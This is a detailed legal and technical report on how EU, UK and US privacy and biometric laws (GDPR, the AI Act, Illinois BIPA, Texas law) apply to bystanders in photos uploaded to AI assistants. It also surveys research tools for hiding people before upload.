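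But if the waiter asks for every photo of himself, the provider doesn't know which pictures show him. It could ask him for a selfie and compare it with every face in its stored images. That would require computing face templates for millions of people, including other users' children, to answer one man's privacy request. A search that large would also mistakenly return pictures of other people, and sending those to the waiter would be a data breach.

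Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a provider acting as controller doesn't have to collect or process extra information only to comply with the law if it has no need to identify people. If it can show that it can't identify a bystander, that person's rights of access and erasure don't apply until they supply information that makes identification possible. Article 11 doesn't suspend the right to object, but under Article 12 a provider can also refuse an objection if it shows that it can't identify the person.

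A selfie is that kind of information, so the waiter could argue that he has done his part by supplying one. The provider could answer that it could identify him from a selfie only by building a face search engine, which Article 11 doesn't require. The provider has the better argument, because not building one protects everyone else in the archive.

Other details would help the provider find the photo without a mass search. If the user shows the waiter the chat, the waiter could send the provider a link to it or the name of the account. The provider could then compare that one photo with the man making the request. It would still have to protect the user, for example by giving the waiter only the part of the photo that shows him, without the rest of the conversation. Often it would be simpler for the waiter to ask the user to delete the photo, though that doesn't help much if he is afraid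 of the user.

Article 11 protects a company less if it already recognises faces. A provider that keeps a gallery of face templates so that its glasses can name people can hardly claim to be unable to find the waiter in it. This seems fair, and it gives providers a reason not to build such galleries. But rights that depend on a request will seldom help most bystanders, and short retention periods matter more for them.

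### When a model has learned from the photo

The GDPR may also cover a model trained on the photo, unless the model is anonymous. In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB to clarify when a model counts as anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, issued that December, the EDPB said regulators should decide case by case, without assuming that a model trained on personal data is anonymous.

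A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or obtain it by asking questions, deliberately or by accident. This must be true for every person in the training data. The waiter's single uncaptioned picture probably leaves nothing recoverable in the model. But a model that has learned to put a name to an actor's face appears to fail the test. Training it to refuse makes the name harder to get through questions, but regulators must also consider people with direct access to the model, who might get around the refusal.

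If a company trained a model on personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase some or all of the training data or, in a serious case, the model itself. The remedy has to be proportionate, and retraining may be enough. Another company that uses the model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully, and should check more thoroughly when the risk is higher. If the model is anonymous, the unlawful training doesn't make its later use unlawful. The GDPR would still cover each new photo that a user uploads to it.

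The opinion leaves some questions about bystanders unanswered. The EDPB did not analyse whether training is compatible with the company's original purpose for collecting the data. This is the central issue when a provider receives a photo to translate a menu and later trains on it. The EDPB also did not examine the rules on sensitive data, which limit what a provider may do with faces and signs of illness.

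### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that the same information could be personal data for a company that could identify the person but not for one that couldn't. A provider could then have argued that the waiter's picture was not personal data because it couldn't identify him. If that argument had succeeded, he would have lost all his GDPR rights against the provider.

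The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the new definition from its first compromise text. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that in April governments also opposed a proposed Article 88c, which would have expressly allowed companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interests.

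That headline was premature. The Council announced its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the position would let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest. The legal basis would be the existing Article 6, and people would have a right to object. The position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers so that the data can't be linked to a person without extra information. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

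The change to the rules on training would probably make little difference to the waiter, since the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can justify training. The right to object would not help him much either. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls it largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data. Pseudonymisation does not suit photos well, since the waiter's face would stay in the picture.

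None of this is law yet, so the existing GDPR still applies. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and online privacy parts of the package, so the text could still change a good deal.

### The UK and California

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, including the household exemption and the rules in Articles 11 and 14. In 2021 a county court in Oxford found that a man had broken data protection law with a doorbell and security cameras that picked up his neighbour's movements and conversations, a result much like *Ryneš*. *Russmedia* does not bind UK courts because it came after Brexit. Parliament has created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests that need no balancing test, which includes preventing crime and protecting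 vulnerable people but not training AI.

California's Consumer Privacy Act regulates businesses above a certain size, so an individual user needs no household exemption. The Act doesn't require a company to have a legal basis for processing a photo. Residents can ask a business what information it has about them, but their right to deletion covers only information the business collected from them. The provider got the café photo from the user, so a waiter in Los Angeles could ask whether the company had his picture but might have no right under this law to have it deleted.

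## When does a face in a photo become biometric data?

Several laws protect bystanders more strongly once software measures their faces. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of biometric data to identify people, and the AI Act bans some uses of such data. Illinois and Texas require companies to get a person's consent before recording their facial geometry. These laws define biometric data differently, and most of them predate assistants that can analyze a photo.

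### The GDPR's test

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data, and PANELFIT, a European research project, divides the definition into four criteria. The data must be personal, result from "specific technical processing", concern someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification.

The café photo fails the second criterion, because taking a picture doesn't extract measurements from the waiter's face. A face template clearly counts as biometric data, but the GDPR's *Recital 51 Protecting sensitive personal data* confirms that a photograph counts only when someone processes it by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication.

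Ireland's Public Services Card shows the difference between a photo and biometric data. The government argued in a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2018) that printing a simple JPEG on the card did not involve sensitive data. But the responsible department also ran face-matching software on applicants' photos, and in 2025 the data protection authority fined it €550,000 for doing so without a valid legal basis.

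The Irish law firm McGarr Solicitors reads the definition more broadly and counts any image of a face that allows identification as biometric data. The definition does give "facial images" as an example, but this reading is hard to reconcile with recital 51 and would put nearly every holiday photo in the GDPR's strictest category.

### Does a vision-language model create biometric data?

A vision-language model turns each patch of a photo into a list of numbers, and some of those lists contain information about the waiter's face. These lists are arguably biometric data, because they result from technical processing and describe his features. Models can also determine, with some accuracy, whether two photos show the same person, so their internal numbers must contain information that distinguishes people. The definition depends on what the data allow, regardless of how the provider intends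 to use them.

On the other hand, the processing is hardly "specific", since the model treats the waiter's face the same way as the menu and doesn't produce a separate template. The numbers may also be too imprecise to identify him uniquely, for example if they would fit one person in every thousand.

A provider might add that the numbers disappear soon after the model answers, but this argument is weaker. In guidelines adopted in 2020, the EDPB considered a hotel that uses cameras to recognise VIP guests who have consented. The cameras also have to scan the other guests, so the EDPB concluded that the system would be unlawful unless all of them consented too.

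The Court of Justice has not settled when a vision-language model creates biometric data from a face in a photo. The most plausible answer is that it does so when it compares two faces or names someone from a face, but not when it describes a scene. Researchers could gather better evidence by extracting the numbers a model computes internally for several photos of the same private person, then checking whether a simple comparison of those numbers reliably distinguishes that person's photos from photos of strangers. If it did, providers would find it hard to deny that the numbers allow identification.

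Even if the numbers are biometric data, the GDPR's stricter rules apply only when a controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* explains. That purpose is present when an assistant names a politician at a rally, but not when it translates a menu. An assistant that names only public figures still runs recognition on every face, so its provider may be processing all of them for that purpose. The stricter rules are less likely to apply to a provider whose assistant never identifies anyone by face.

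### Data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly

Those stricter rules are in Article 9. Unless an exception applies, it prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, as well as processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that people have clearly made public themselves, and protecting the life of someone unable to consent. They do not include legitimate interests, the legal basis providers are likely to use for ordinary photos.

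A photo can reveal a sensitive trait indirectly. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in case C-184/20 (2022). A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. Some named the person's spouse or partner, so readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation. The court held that Article 9 of the GDPR also protects data that reveal a sensitive trait through comparison or deduction.

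Two later rulings make this more relevant to assistants. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. In 2024 it held that a customer's online order for non-prescription medicines is health data, even though the medicines might be for someone else.

Suppose the user asks what the pills beside the friend's plate are for, and the assistant replies that she probably has multiple sclerosis. The household exemption may cover the user, but the provider is processing information about her health. The medicine ruling suggests that Article 9 applies even if the pills might belong to another guest. The provider would normally need the friend's explicit consent, which she hasn't given. The same applies if the assistant concludes from a woman's headscarf that she is Muslim. If someone has collapsed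 on the pavement, the exception for protecting life could allow the assistant to infer that they need help.

Taken literally, these rulings would make a great many photos sensitive, because pictures of people often show glasses, a wheelchair or a cross on a necklace. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines avoid this by treating footage of someone in a wheelchair as ordinary data unless the controller uses it to deduce something sensitive. But they came before the three rulings, and the 2023 ruling makes the company's aim irrelevant, so it is unclear how far providers can still rely on the guidelines.

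A workable compromise would treat storing a photo as ordinary processing and drawing conclusions about the person in it as sensitive processing. Saying that a woman is wearing a headscarf repeats what the photo shows, but saying that she is Muslim creates a new record of her religion. The Lithuanian case doesn't fully support this compromise, because publishing the partner's name counted as sensitive processing even though no one had written down the conclusion. Still, a provider's legal risk rises when its assistant states an inference, and rises further when the assistant saves it to memory.

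The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have added an exception for sensitive data that remained in an AI system despite the developer's efforts to remove it. If removing the data took disproportionate effort, the developer would have had to keep it out of the system's answers instead. The exception would therefore have helped a provider that accidentally trained on the lunch photo more than one whose assistant disclosed the friend's illness.

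### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it doesn't require that the data can uniquely identify someone. Numbers that describe a face without identifying anyone could therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR. The Act also bans certain practices outright, and three of these bans matter most for photos of bystanders.

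| Banned practice | Example it would catch | Example it would not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | A provider gathers faces from across the web so that its assistant can name strangers | An assistant looks for other copies of one dating profile photo |
| Sorting individuals by race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation, using biometric data | A tool labels people in a crowd as gay from their faces | An assistant guesses someone's religion from a headscarf, or an illness from a pale face |
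| Inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | A restaurant chain asks an assistant which waiters look resentful | A user asks whether a friend looks sad at lunch |

The scraping ban covers databases for recognising people. It would apply to a company that built a face search engine by copying photos indiscriminately, but probably not to one that trained a general model on web photos without creating a way to look people up. If such a model learned to recognise actors anyway, the company could argue that a model isn't a database.

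The AI Act's ban on sorting people leaves out health and covers only conclusions drawn from biometric data. Clothes are not biometric data, so Article 9 of the GDPR protects the woman in the headscarf better than this ban does. The Act also defines a biometric categorisation system as one meant to assign people to categories, so a provider could argue that its assistant falls outside the definition because it is meant for general use. That argument would be weaker if the provider advertised the assistant for sorting people or knew that customers relied on it for that. The ban would still apply to an employer who used the assistant to sort applicants' photos by race, because it covers use as well as sale.

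The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions depends on the setting. A manager who uploads a photo of a staff meeting and asks who is angry could break it, but someone who asks the same about a family dinner would not. The Act also distinguishes emotions from visible expressions and from physical states such as tiredness, so an assistant could tell the manager that an employee is frowning or looks tired, but not that he resents his job.

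These bans have applied since February 2, 2025, and the rules on fines since August 2 of that year. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Some systems that are not banned still count as high-risk, including those that recognise emotions in other settings and those that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a gallery. The requirements for these systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2, 2027. They also agreed to ban AI systems that create sexual images of real people without consent, with a deadline of December 2, 2026. That ban could help a woman whose photo a user uploads for a sexualised edit.

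### Illinois protects people, not just customers

In March, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of Meta's glasses who said that US privacy laws protect the wearer but not the people being filmed. Illinois is an important exception. It passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. Under BIPA, a company must tell people in writing that it is collecting their biometric data, why, and for how long, and must get their written permission. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data.

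Individuals can sue and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2024 the Illinois legislature limited each person to one award for repeated scans by the same company using the same method. Awards can still total huge sums when a class action covers millions of people.

BIPA defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry, and expressly excludes photographs. It also covers "biometric information", which is information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, but not information derived from excluded items. Companies therefore argued that the law doesn't cover a face template made from a photo, because it excludes photos.

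#### Rivera v. Google

Lindabeth Rivera did not use Google Photos, but someone else uploaded pictures of her, and she alleged that Google made a template of her face from them. Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that only a scan of a person who is physically present could count as biometric data.

In *Rivera v. Google Inc* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to dismiss a biometric privacy suit over Google's face templates. Judge Edmond Chang reasoned that the law's definition of a biometric identifier lists kinds of measurement without limiting how a company takes them. He thought such a limit unlikely because advances in technology had prompted the law, Courthouse News reports. A template could therefore count as a scan of face geometry even though Google made it from a photo. He saw the law's second category, biometric information,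 as a safeguard against companies that convert an identifier into another format to avoid the law, according to Proskauer's *Court refuses to dismiss biometric privacy action over facial recognition technology* (2017).

Google won the federal case in December 2018 for a different reason. Chang found that the plaintiffs had not suffered the concrete injury that federal courts require, as Google's lawyers at Perkins Coie describe in *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds*. The ruling did not prevent a claim in state court, and in 2022 Google agreed to pay $100 million to settle one. The settlement covered Illinois residents who appeared in pictures on Google Photos, even if they had never used the service.

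#### Monroy v. Shutterfly

Alejandro Monroy sued Shutterfly, a photo-sharing company, after a user in Chicago uploaded a picture of him and tagged it with his name. He alleged that Shutterfly's software had extracted a template from his face. Shutterfly made much the same argument as Google, and the same court rejected it in *Monroy v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (2017).

Judge Joan Gottschall pointed out that software can also obtain fingerprints and retina scans from images, so nothing in the list implies that the person must be present. *Face Scanning Lawsuit Against Shutterfly Survives Motion to Dismiss*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that she acknowledged the appeal of Shutterfly's argument, given how the law treats information derived from photographs. But accepting it would have limited "scan of face geometry" to scans made in person.

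Both 2017 rulings came before the courts had examined the evidence. They established that a person in someone else's photo could have a claim, but they did not decide whether either company had broken the law.

#### Zellmer v. Meta

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature turned each face into a list of numbers that Facebook called a "face signature". It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature whether or not it found a match.

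The trial court ruled for Meta because it thought Facebook couldn't get consent from every stranger in a user's photos. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reasoning. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" data, so it must protect people who aren't customers. The judges accepted that this could be a heavy burden for companies, but said Illinois courts apply clear statutory text even when the results are harsh.

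Zellmer still lost, because the Ninth Circuit held that a scan counts as a biometric "identifier" only if it can identify someone, and that his face signature could not. Meta's product manager had testified that nobody could reconstruct a face from the numbers in a signature and that people who didn't use Facebook remained anonymous to it. Zellmer argued that a signature could predict a person's age and gender, but the judges said that those don't identify anyone and noted that the software had mistakenly matched Zellmer to a woman.

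The ruling's weak point is that no template identifies a person until software compares it with something. Facebook computed signatures to recognise friends. Zellmer's was the same kind of data as any other signature, and it couldn't identify him only because Facebook had no stored template of him. On the other hand, Facebook deleted the signature almost at once, so he faced much less risk than someone whose template a company keeps. The Ninth Circuit left open whether making and immediately deleting a signature counts as "collecting" it.

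Other courts may not follow this reading. In an earlier case about YouTube (reproduced on FindLaw), a federal court in California rejected the argument that face data must be able to identify someone. The tools at issue included one for blurring faces, so a feature meant to protect bystanders can itself create a legal risk. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), notes that the Ninth Circuit is not the leading authority on an Illinois law, and that a disagreement between courts might eventually need a ruling from a supreme court.

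An AI provider would probably cite *Zellmer* if a bystander sued over a photo in a chat. The model's internal numbers are usually temporary, and the provider has no face template of the bystander to compare them with. The defence would be much weaker if the photo showed an actor the model can name, because the numbers can then plainly be used to identify the person.

### Texas and its two large settlements

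Texas also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures their face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can sue, not the bystander, and the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation.

Texas sued Meta in 2022, accusing it of exploiting the biometric data of millions of Texans, including people who did not use its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Texas sues Meta, saying it misused facial recognition data* (2022). Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion. Google agreed in 2025 to pay the state $1.375 billion over claims that covered face and voice data as well as location tracking and private browsing. Because both cases settled, no court decided whether creating a template of a non-user's face broke the law.

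Texas amended the law, effective January 1, 2026. A company can no longer treat a photo on the internet as consent unless the person shown made it public themselves, which helps people whose friends or grandparents post their pictures. But the amended law also exempts developing and operating AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. The exemption probably covers an assistant that describes the waiter, but it does not cover glasses that name him.

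### Lawsuits over AI assistants and glasses

Earlier biometric lawsuits often concerned fingerprint scanners at work. Mondaq's *From timeclocks to AI notetakers* describes a newer kind, in which plaintiffs allege that AI software generated biometric information by analysing ordinary audio or video.

Besides their claims about glasses, the families who sued Meta over NameTag in September 2026 allege that Meta trained its image models, including Emu and Muse Image, on Facebook and Instagram photos, and that the training created and stored biometric information about the people shown, according to a press release from their lawyers published by Orange Leader. If a court agreed, BIPA could apply to a model that never names anyone. But the plaintiffs would have to show that the model contains something like a scan of a particular face, which is doubtful for someone who appears in a few uncaptioned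 pictures.

AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports that Meta called the lawsuit "without merit". In November, Meta asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a proposed class action over training AI on users' facial data. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* summarises two of its arguments: the plaintiffs can't show that Meta used their particular photos, and Meta is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA does exempt certain financial institutions, but if owning one were enough to exempt the whole company, other technology firms could escape the law in the same way.

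A lawsuit against Grok is the closest case to the café photo. Cesar Padilla uploaded selfies and asked for edited images, including a professional headshot, and alleges that Grok captured his biometric data without written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). The company may argue that Padilla agreed to its terms as a user, but a friend in an uploaded group photo would not have agreed to anything. Biometric Update's *Grok's image processing feature is a mass violation of biometric privacy laws* quotes a similar criticism of limiting Grok's image tool to paying customers, a restriction that doesn't protect the people in the pictures those customers upload.

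Anthropic also faces a BIPA claim, but over an identity check. Sostav's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* (2026) reports that, to recover his account, a user had to upload his driving licence and let the company photograph him. He alleges that Anthropic didn't tell him how long it would keep the data. An identity check measures a face to confirm who someone is, so this case may have little bearing on photos in ordinary chats.

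Two lawsuits filed against delivery robot makers in Chicago on October 9, 2026, allege that the robots scan the faces and hands of passers-by as well as customers, Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*. Coco Robotics says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago. Serve Robotics says its systems are not designed to identify anyone, a defence that would fit the reasoning in *Zellmer*.

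A class action against Apple may produce a ruling on face matching done on phones. In June 2026 a federal judge allowed the case, which concerns face scans in Apple's Photos app, to advance (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can't shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). The app groups faces on the user's own device. If Apple is liable for those face templates, a provider could also be liable for a gallery of friends' faces on a blind user's phone, and would need each friend's written permission in Illinois. A feature that enrols friends in person could ask for permission during enrolment.

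### One request to name the waiter

Suppose the user uploads the café photo and asks for the waiter's full name. The assistant might read his badge and search the café's website, or it might process the photo and reply that it doesn't identify people from their faces. An assistant with a gallery of identified faces might match his face to one of them.

| Law | Badge and web search | Processes the photo, then declines | Matches his face against a gallery |
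|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | Requires his explicit consent |
| EU AI Act | No ban | No ban | Banned if the provider built the gallery by untargeted scraping |
| Illinois | Does not apply | Untested | Requires his written consent if he is in the gallery; disputed if he isn't |
| Texas | Does not apply | Probably exempt | Requires his consent, but only the state can sue |

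A provider is unlikely to have the waiter's consent to match his face against a gallery. It also couldn't easily rely on a photo he had posted publicly, because making a picture public is different from making a face template public. If he isn't in the gallery, the EDPB's hotel example suggests EU law still protects him from the scan, while the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests Illinois law does not.

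The biometric rules in the four laws don't prevent the assistant from finding the waiter's surname through his badge. In the EU, the provider would still need an ordinary legal basis for looking him up. In Chicago, the waiter could claim up to $5,000 under BIPA if the assistant recognised his face without permission, but nothing under that law if it found his name from his badge.

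## Can the people in a photo be hidden before the assistant sees it?

The waiter in the café photo can't use most of his legal rights, because he doesn't know that a provider has his picture. If the user's phone hid him before uploading the photo, he wouldn't need to know. The provider would have no face to store, show to contractors or train on. But the phone would have to decide whom to hide, and then hide enough of each person to prevent recognition without removing details the assistant needs to answer the user.

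### Telling a passer-by from a subject

Early systems for hiding bystanders in photos required bystanders to broadcast their wishes from a phone or wear a marker. In 2020, Hasan and colleagues tried to identify bystanders from the photo alone. They took 2,583 photos, each showing one to five people, from a large public collection and marked one person at a time, which gave 5,000 cases. At least three of 387 American crowdworkers judged each case, labelling the person a subject or a bystander and giving reasons. The workers also rated whether the person was posing, seemed willing to be in the photo, and could be replaced by a similar-looking stranger without changing the photo's purpose.

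After the researchers dropped unusable and tied cases, 2,287 subjects and 1,515 bystanders remained. Workers most often called someone a bystander because the photo wasn't focused on them or because they happened to be there. The rating that best predicted the label was whether a stranger could take the person's place.

Software can't measure that directly, so Hasan and colleagues estimated it in two steps. The first model used body pose, facial expression and general visual features to predict the workers' ratings. A second model combined some of those predictions with the person's size in the frame to assign the label.

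| Information the software used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always answering "subject") | 60% |
| Raw pixels showing the person | 66% |
| Size, distance from the centre, number of people | 76% |
| Visual features, pose and facial expression | 78% |
| Size and predicted ratings | 85% |
| Size and the workers' actual ratings | 86% |

None of these versions measured gaze. BystandAR, a headset system, uses the wearer's gaze and voice to work out who the wearer is talking to, but an ordinary photo doesn't record either.

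Accuracy on 600 people from a second collection was 91.2% when all workers agreed about a person and 78.6% when only two thirds did, close to the original 93% and 80%. The workers were unanimous about only 34% of the people in the main set. Newer models can probably interpret a scene better, but they can't settle cases where people disagree about who the photo is of.

If errors were independent, software that is 85% accurate would classify the friend, the waiter and the child all correctly 61% of the time (0.85³). Even a perfect classifier would leave the friend visible because she is the subject. That is reasonable for a holiday album, but it doesn't protect her when the user only wants the menu translated.

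### Ways to hide someone

| Method | What the provider receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Part of the picture | Fails if a person overlaps with what the user is asking about |
| Blurring or blacking out | The scene with faces or bodies obscured | The model may misread what is left |
| Synthetic replacement | The scene with an invented face or body | The assistant may describe someone who wasn't there |
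| Masking high-risk details | Most of the picture, without items such as card numbers | Software has to decide what is high-risk |
| Text description | Words only | The assistant can't see anything the description omits |

A phone can crop, blur or mask a photo itself. Generating convincing synthetic people to replace the real ones takes more computing power, so some systems do it on a server, which must not receive the original photo.

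Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Without Exposing*, show that crude masking can lead a model to give implausible answers. Their method replaces a sensitive region with similar invented content and keeps the rest of the scene close to the original, but it can change a face's apparent age, ethnicity or gender. This does little harm if the user is asking about a menu in the photo. But a blind user who asks what her friend looks like would get a fluent description of a person who doesn't exist. This is arguably worse than the obscured faces in Be My Eyes, because she might not notice anything was wrong.

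A text description can replace the image or help filter it. In *Privacy Preserving Semantic Communications in Wireless Edge Networks with Vision Language Models* (2026), a device sends a server an encrypted description of the picture. The server checks the description for sensitive content, and the device then cuts the sensitive regions out of the image. The server can only act on what the device's small model detected, and a description that mentions the friend's pills has already disclosed them.

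### Hiding what the question doesn't need

A user who asks about the menu doesn't need the waiter's face, while a blind user who asks what the waiter's badge says does need the badge. Zaree, Malayil and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs*, built a filter, QGVM, that adapts to the question. It runs on the user's side and works in four steps:

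1. It finds the parts of the picture that the question refers to.
2. It separately lists all the faces, text, screens, number plates and other sensitive items it can detect.
3. A small language model reads the question, without the image, and estimates whether answering requires each type of item. Further checks choose which items of that type to show.
4. It blacks out the rest and sends the picture with a note that the black areas are intentional.

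In a test on images with sensitive content, face recognition software could re-identify 98.9% of faces in the unprotected images when the question didn't require seeing the faces. An earlier method that keeps the relevant parts of an image reduced this to 27.7%, and QGVM reduced it to 4.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 still answered 86.5% of the questions correctly using the images QGVM produced.

Zaree and colleagues also paired questions about the same image, only one of which required a sensitive detail. QGVM handled 69.6% of the pairs correctly, compared with 29.1% for cropping to the relevant area, but it still made a mistake on about three pairs in ten.

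QGVM assumes that the user may disclose whatever the question requires. It should therefore leave the waiter's badge visible if the user asks who he is, and the friend's face visible if the user asks whether she looks ill. It protects people from being uploaded by accident, which is probably how most bystanders' images reach a provider, but it does little to protect them from a user who is curious about them. The assistant must still decide whether to answer such a user's questions.

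### Tools that advise the user

Other tools let the user choose what to hide. *Imago Obscura* (Monteiro, Wu and Das, 2025) describes an image editor in which users state why they are sharing a photo and what worries them about it. The editor then identifies risks, including bystanders in the background, and lets them blur, remove or replace the people or objects involved.

Fifteen people tried the tool on four of their own photos each, two they had shared online and two they had held back. Their ratings of privacy risk fell by 2.26 points on a five-point scale for the photos they had held back, but did not change significantly for the ones they had shared. One participant had never thought of obscuring the cashiers and other workers in her pictures until the tool flagged them.

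These ratings measure how safe people felt, and some participants became more confident because they believed the tool had dealt with every risk. In a separate technical test, the tool identified sensitive objects with about 70% accuracy. It finds risks by sending the unedited photo to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so it can't hide the waiter from OpenAI. Monteiro and colleagues designed it for sharing photos with other people and left the risk from AI providers out of scope, but they suggest that a model on the user's own device could find the risks instead.

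In *Beyond Blanket Masking*, Murrugarra-LLerena, Niu and colleagues (2025) address photos taken by blind people, who may not know that a bank statement is in the frame. Their system, FiG-Priv, hides only the riskiest text on an object like this. It ranks the risks using 5,906 news stories about identity theft, in which one exposed detail often led to another.

The researchers tested the system on photos that blind people had taken of props, such as fake credit cards. Human raters gave its masking 3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for covering the whole object. But it preserved 26% more of the image, and models classified 11% more of the questions as answerable. The system leaves a pregnancy test box fully visible because its ranking counts only financial loss. It also isn't designed to hide faces, so it would protect the friend's bank card better than the friend's face.

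Chaudhari and colleagues put numbers on the trade-off. Their prototype gives each answer a privacy leakage score from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the answer from the edited photo is to the answer from the original:

privacy gain = leakage before editing − leakage after editing

utility loss = 1 − similarity of the two answers

If editing cuts the leakage from 0.6 to 0.1 and the answers about the original and edited photos have a similarity of 0.8, the privacy gain is 0.5 and the utility loss is 0.2. The user can compare several edits this way and upload the preferred one. The original stays private only if a model on the user's device produces the answers being compared.

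They tested the prototype on 736 landmark photos with LLaVA-1.5, an old open model. Leakage was 10% or less for 90% of answers from blurred images and 86% of answers from masked ones, which doesn't support their conclusion that masking protects privacy better. They also measured privacy and usefulness with the same questions. When the question is where a photo was taken, a useful answer is also a leak, so the test can't show how well the tool would hide a waiter while preserving a menu in the same photo.

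### Letting bystanders signal

BLINDSPOT, by Al Aaraj and Markopoulou, lets bystanders tell a nearby camera to blur their faces, while the tools above leave that decision to the user or the software. Bystanders can swipe a hand across the face, wear a small light that blinks a coded message, or carry a radio tag that shows the camera where they are. The camera blurs the face before it stores or sends the video.

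| | Hand swipe | Blinking light | Radio tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 3 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Accuracy, one person standing still in normal light | 90–100% | 85–100% | 85–100% |
| Accuracy, six people moving | 82.5% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Typical delay | 0.2 seconds | 0.65 seconds | 2 seconds |

Each method has a weakness. With six people moving around, ordinary hand movements registered as a signal in 9% of trials. Bright light reduced the blinking light's accuracy to 65% at 10 metres. The tag never triggered by mistake, but it is expensive and slow. Four of the five people in a user study liked the tag best, mainly because nobody else could see them using it.

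A stranger might also send a false signal to unblur someone else's face. BLINDSPOT therefore uses the face's size in the image to estimate its distance, and compares this with the distance of the hand, light or tag. It rejects the signal if the two differ by more than 10%. At 3 metres, the distances can differ by about 30 centimetres, so this check alone wouldn't stop somebody standing right beside the victim. The camera also checks that the signal comes from close to the face. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou did not test deliberate radio spoofing or replayed signals.

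To be hidden by BLINDSPOT, bystanders have to notice the camera, know the signal, and perhaps buy a device, and the camera has to support the system. Noticing the camera is difficult when a phone looks the same whether its owner is filming or texting, or when the recording light on Meta's glasses is off. Children can't reasonably be expected to do any of this. Someone may also take a snapshot before a two-second signal arrives, and no signal reaches a photo that a user saves from a group chat.

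Faces in BLINDSPOT start out visible, so a bystander who does nothing gets no protection. SITARA, a system described in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*, blurs every face by default and restores it only if the person consents. That default suits the waiter much better, but it spoils many pictures that nobody would have minded.

### Recognising people without their faces

People can sometimes be identified even when their faces are hidden. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which software re-identifies people by their clothing, gait and belongings. Covering the face still helps. In *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025), systems trained to recognise whole bodies generally became less accurate when researchers obscured the face.

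Hiding faces may help less for people whose clothes already cover much of the face. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) found that, for such people, software that matched whole bodies outperformed software that matched only faces.

*MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for smart glasses that covers each person's entire body with a plain grey rectangle before the video leaves the device. Software that tried to recognise people from the rectangles was right 10.9% of the time, no better than chance (11.1%). The system can later replace each rectangle with a synthetic person who moves in a similar way. In video, though not in photos, an attacker who trained software on the altered movements could still identify 26% of people, down from 90%.

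Covering a person with a rectangle doesn't hide clues to their identity in the rest of the photo. If a family photo shows the friend's husband and both their children around a table, the provider can guess who is under the fourth rectangle. *VeilLens* (Jin and Li, 2026) tries to find and edit such clues, then checks what a model can still infer. The tool reduced the share of photos that Gemini 3.1 Pro could place within half a kilometre from 40.2% to 14.6%, so the model could still locate about one photo in seven.

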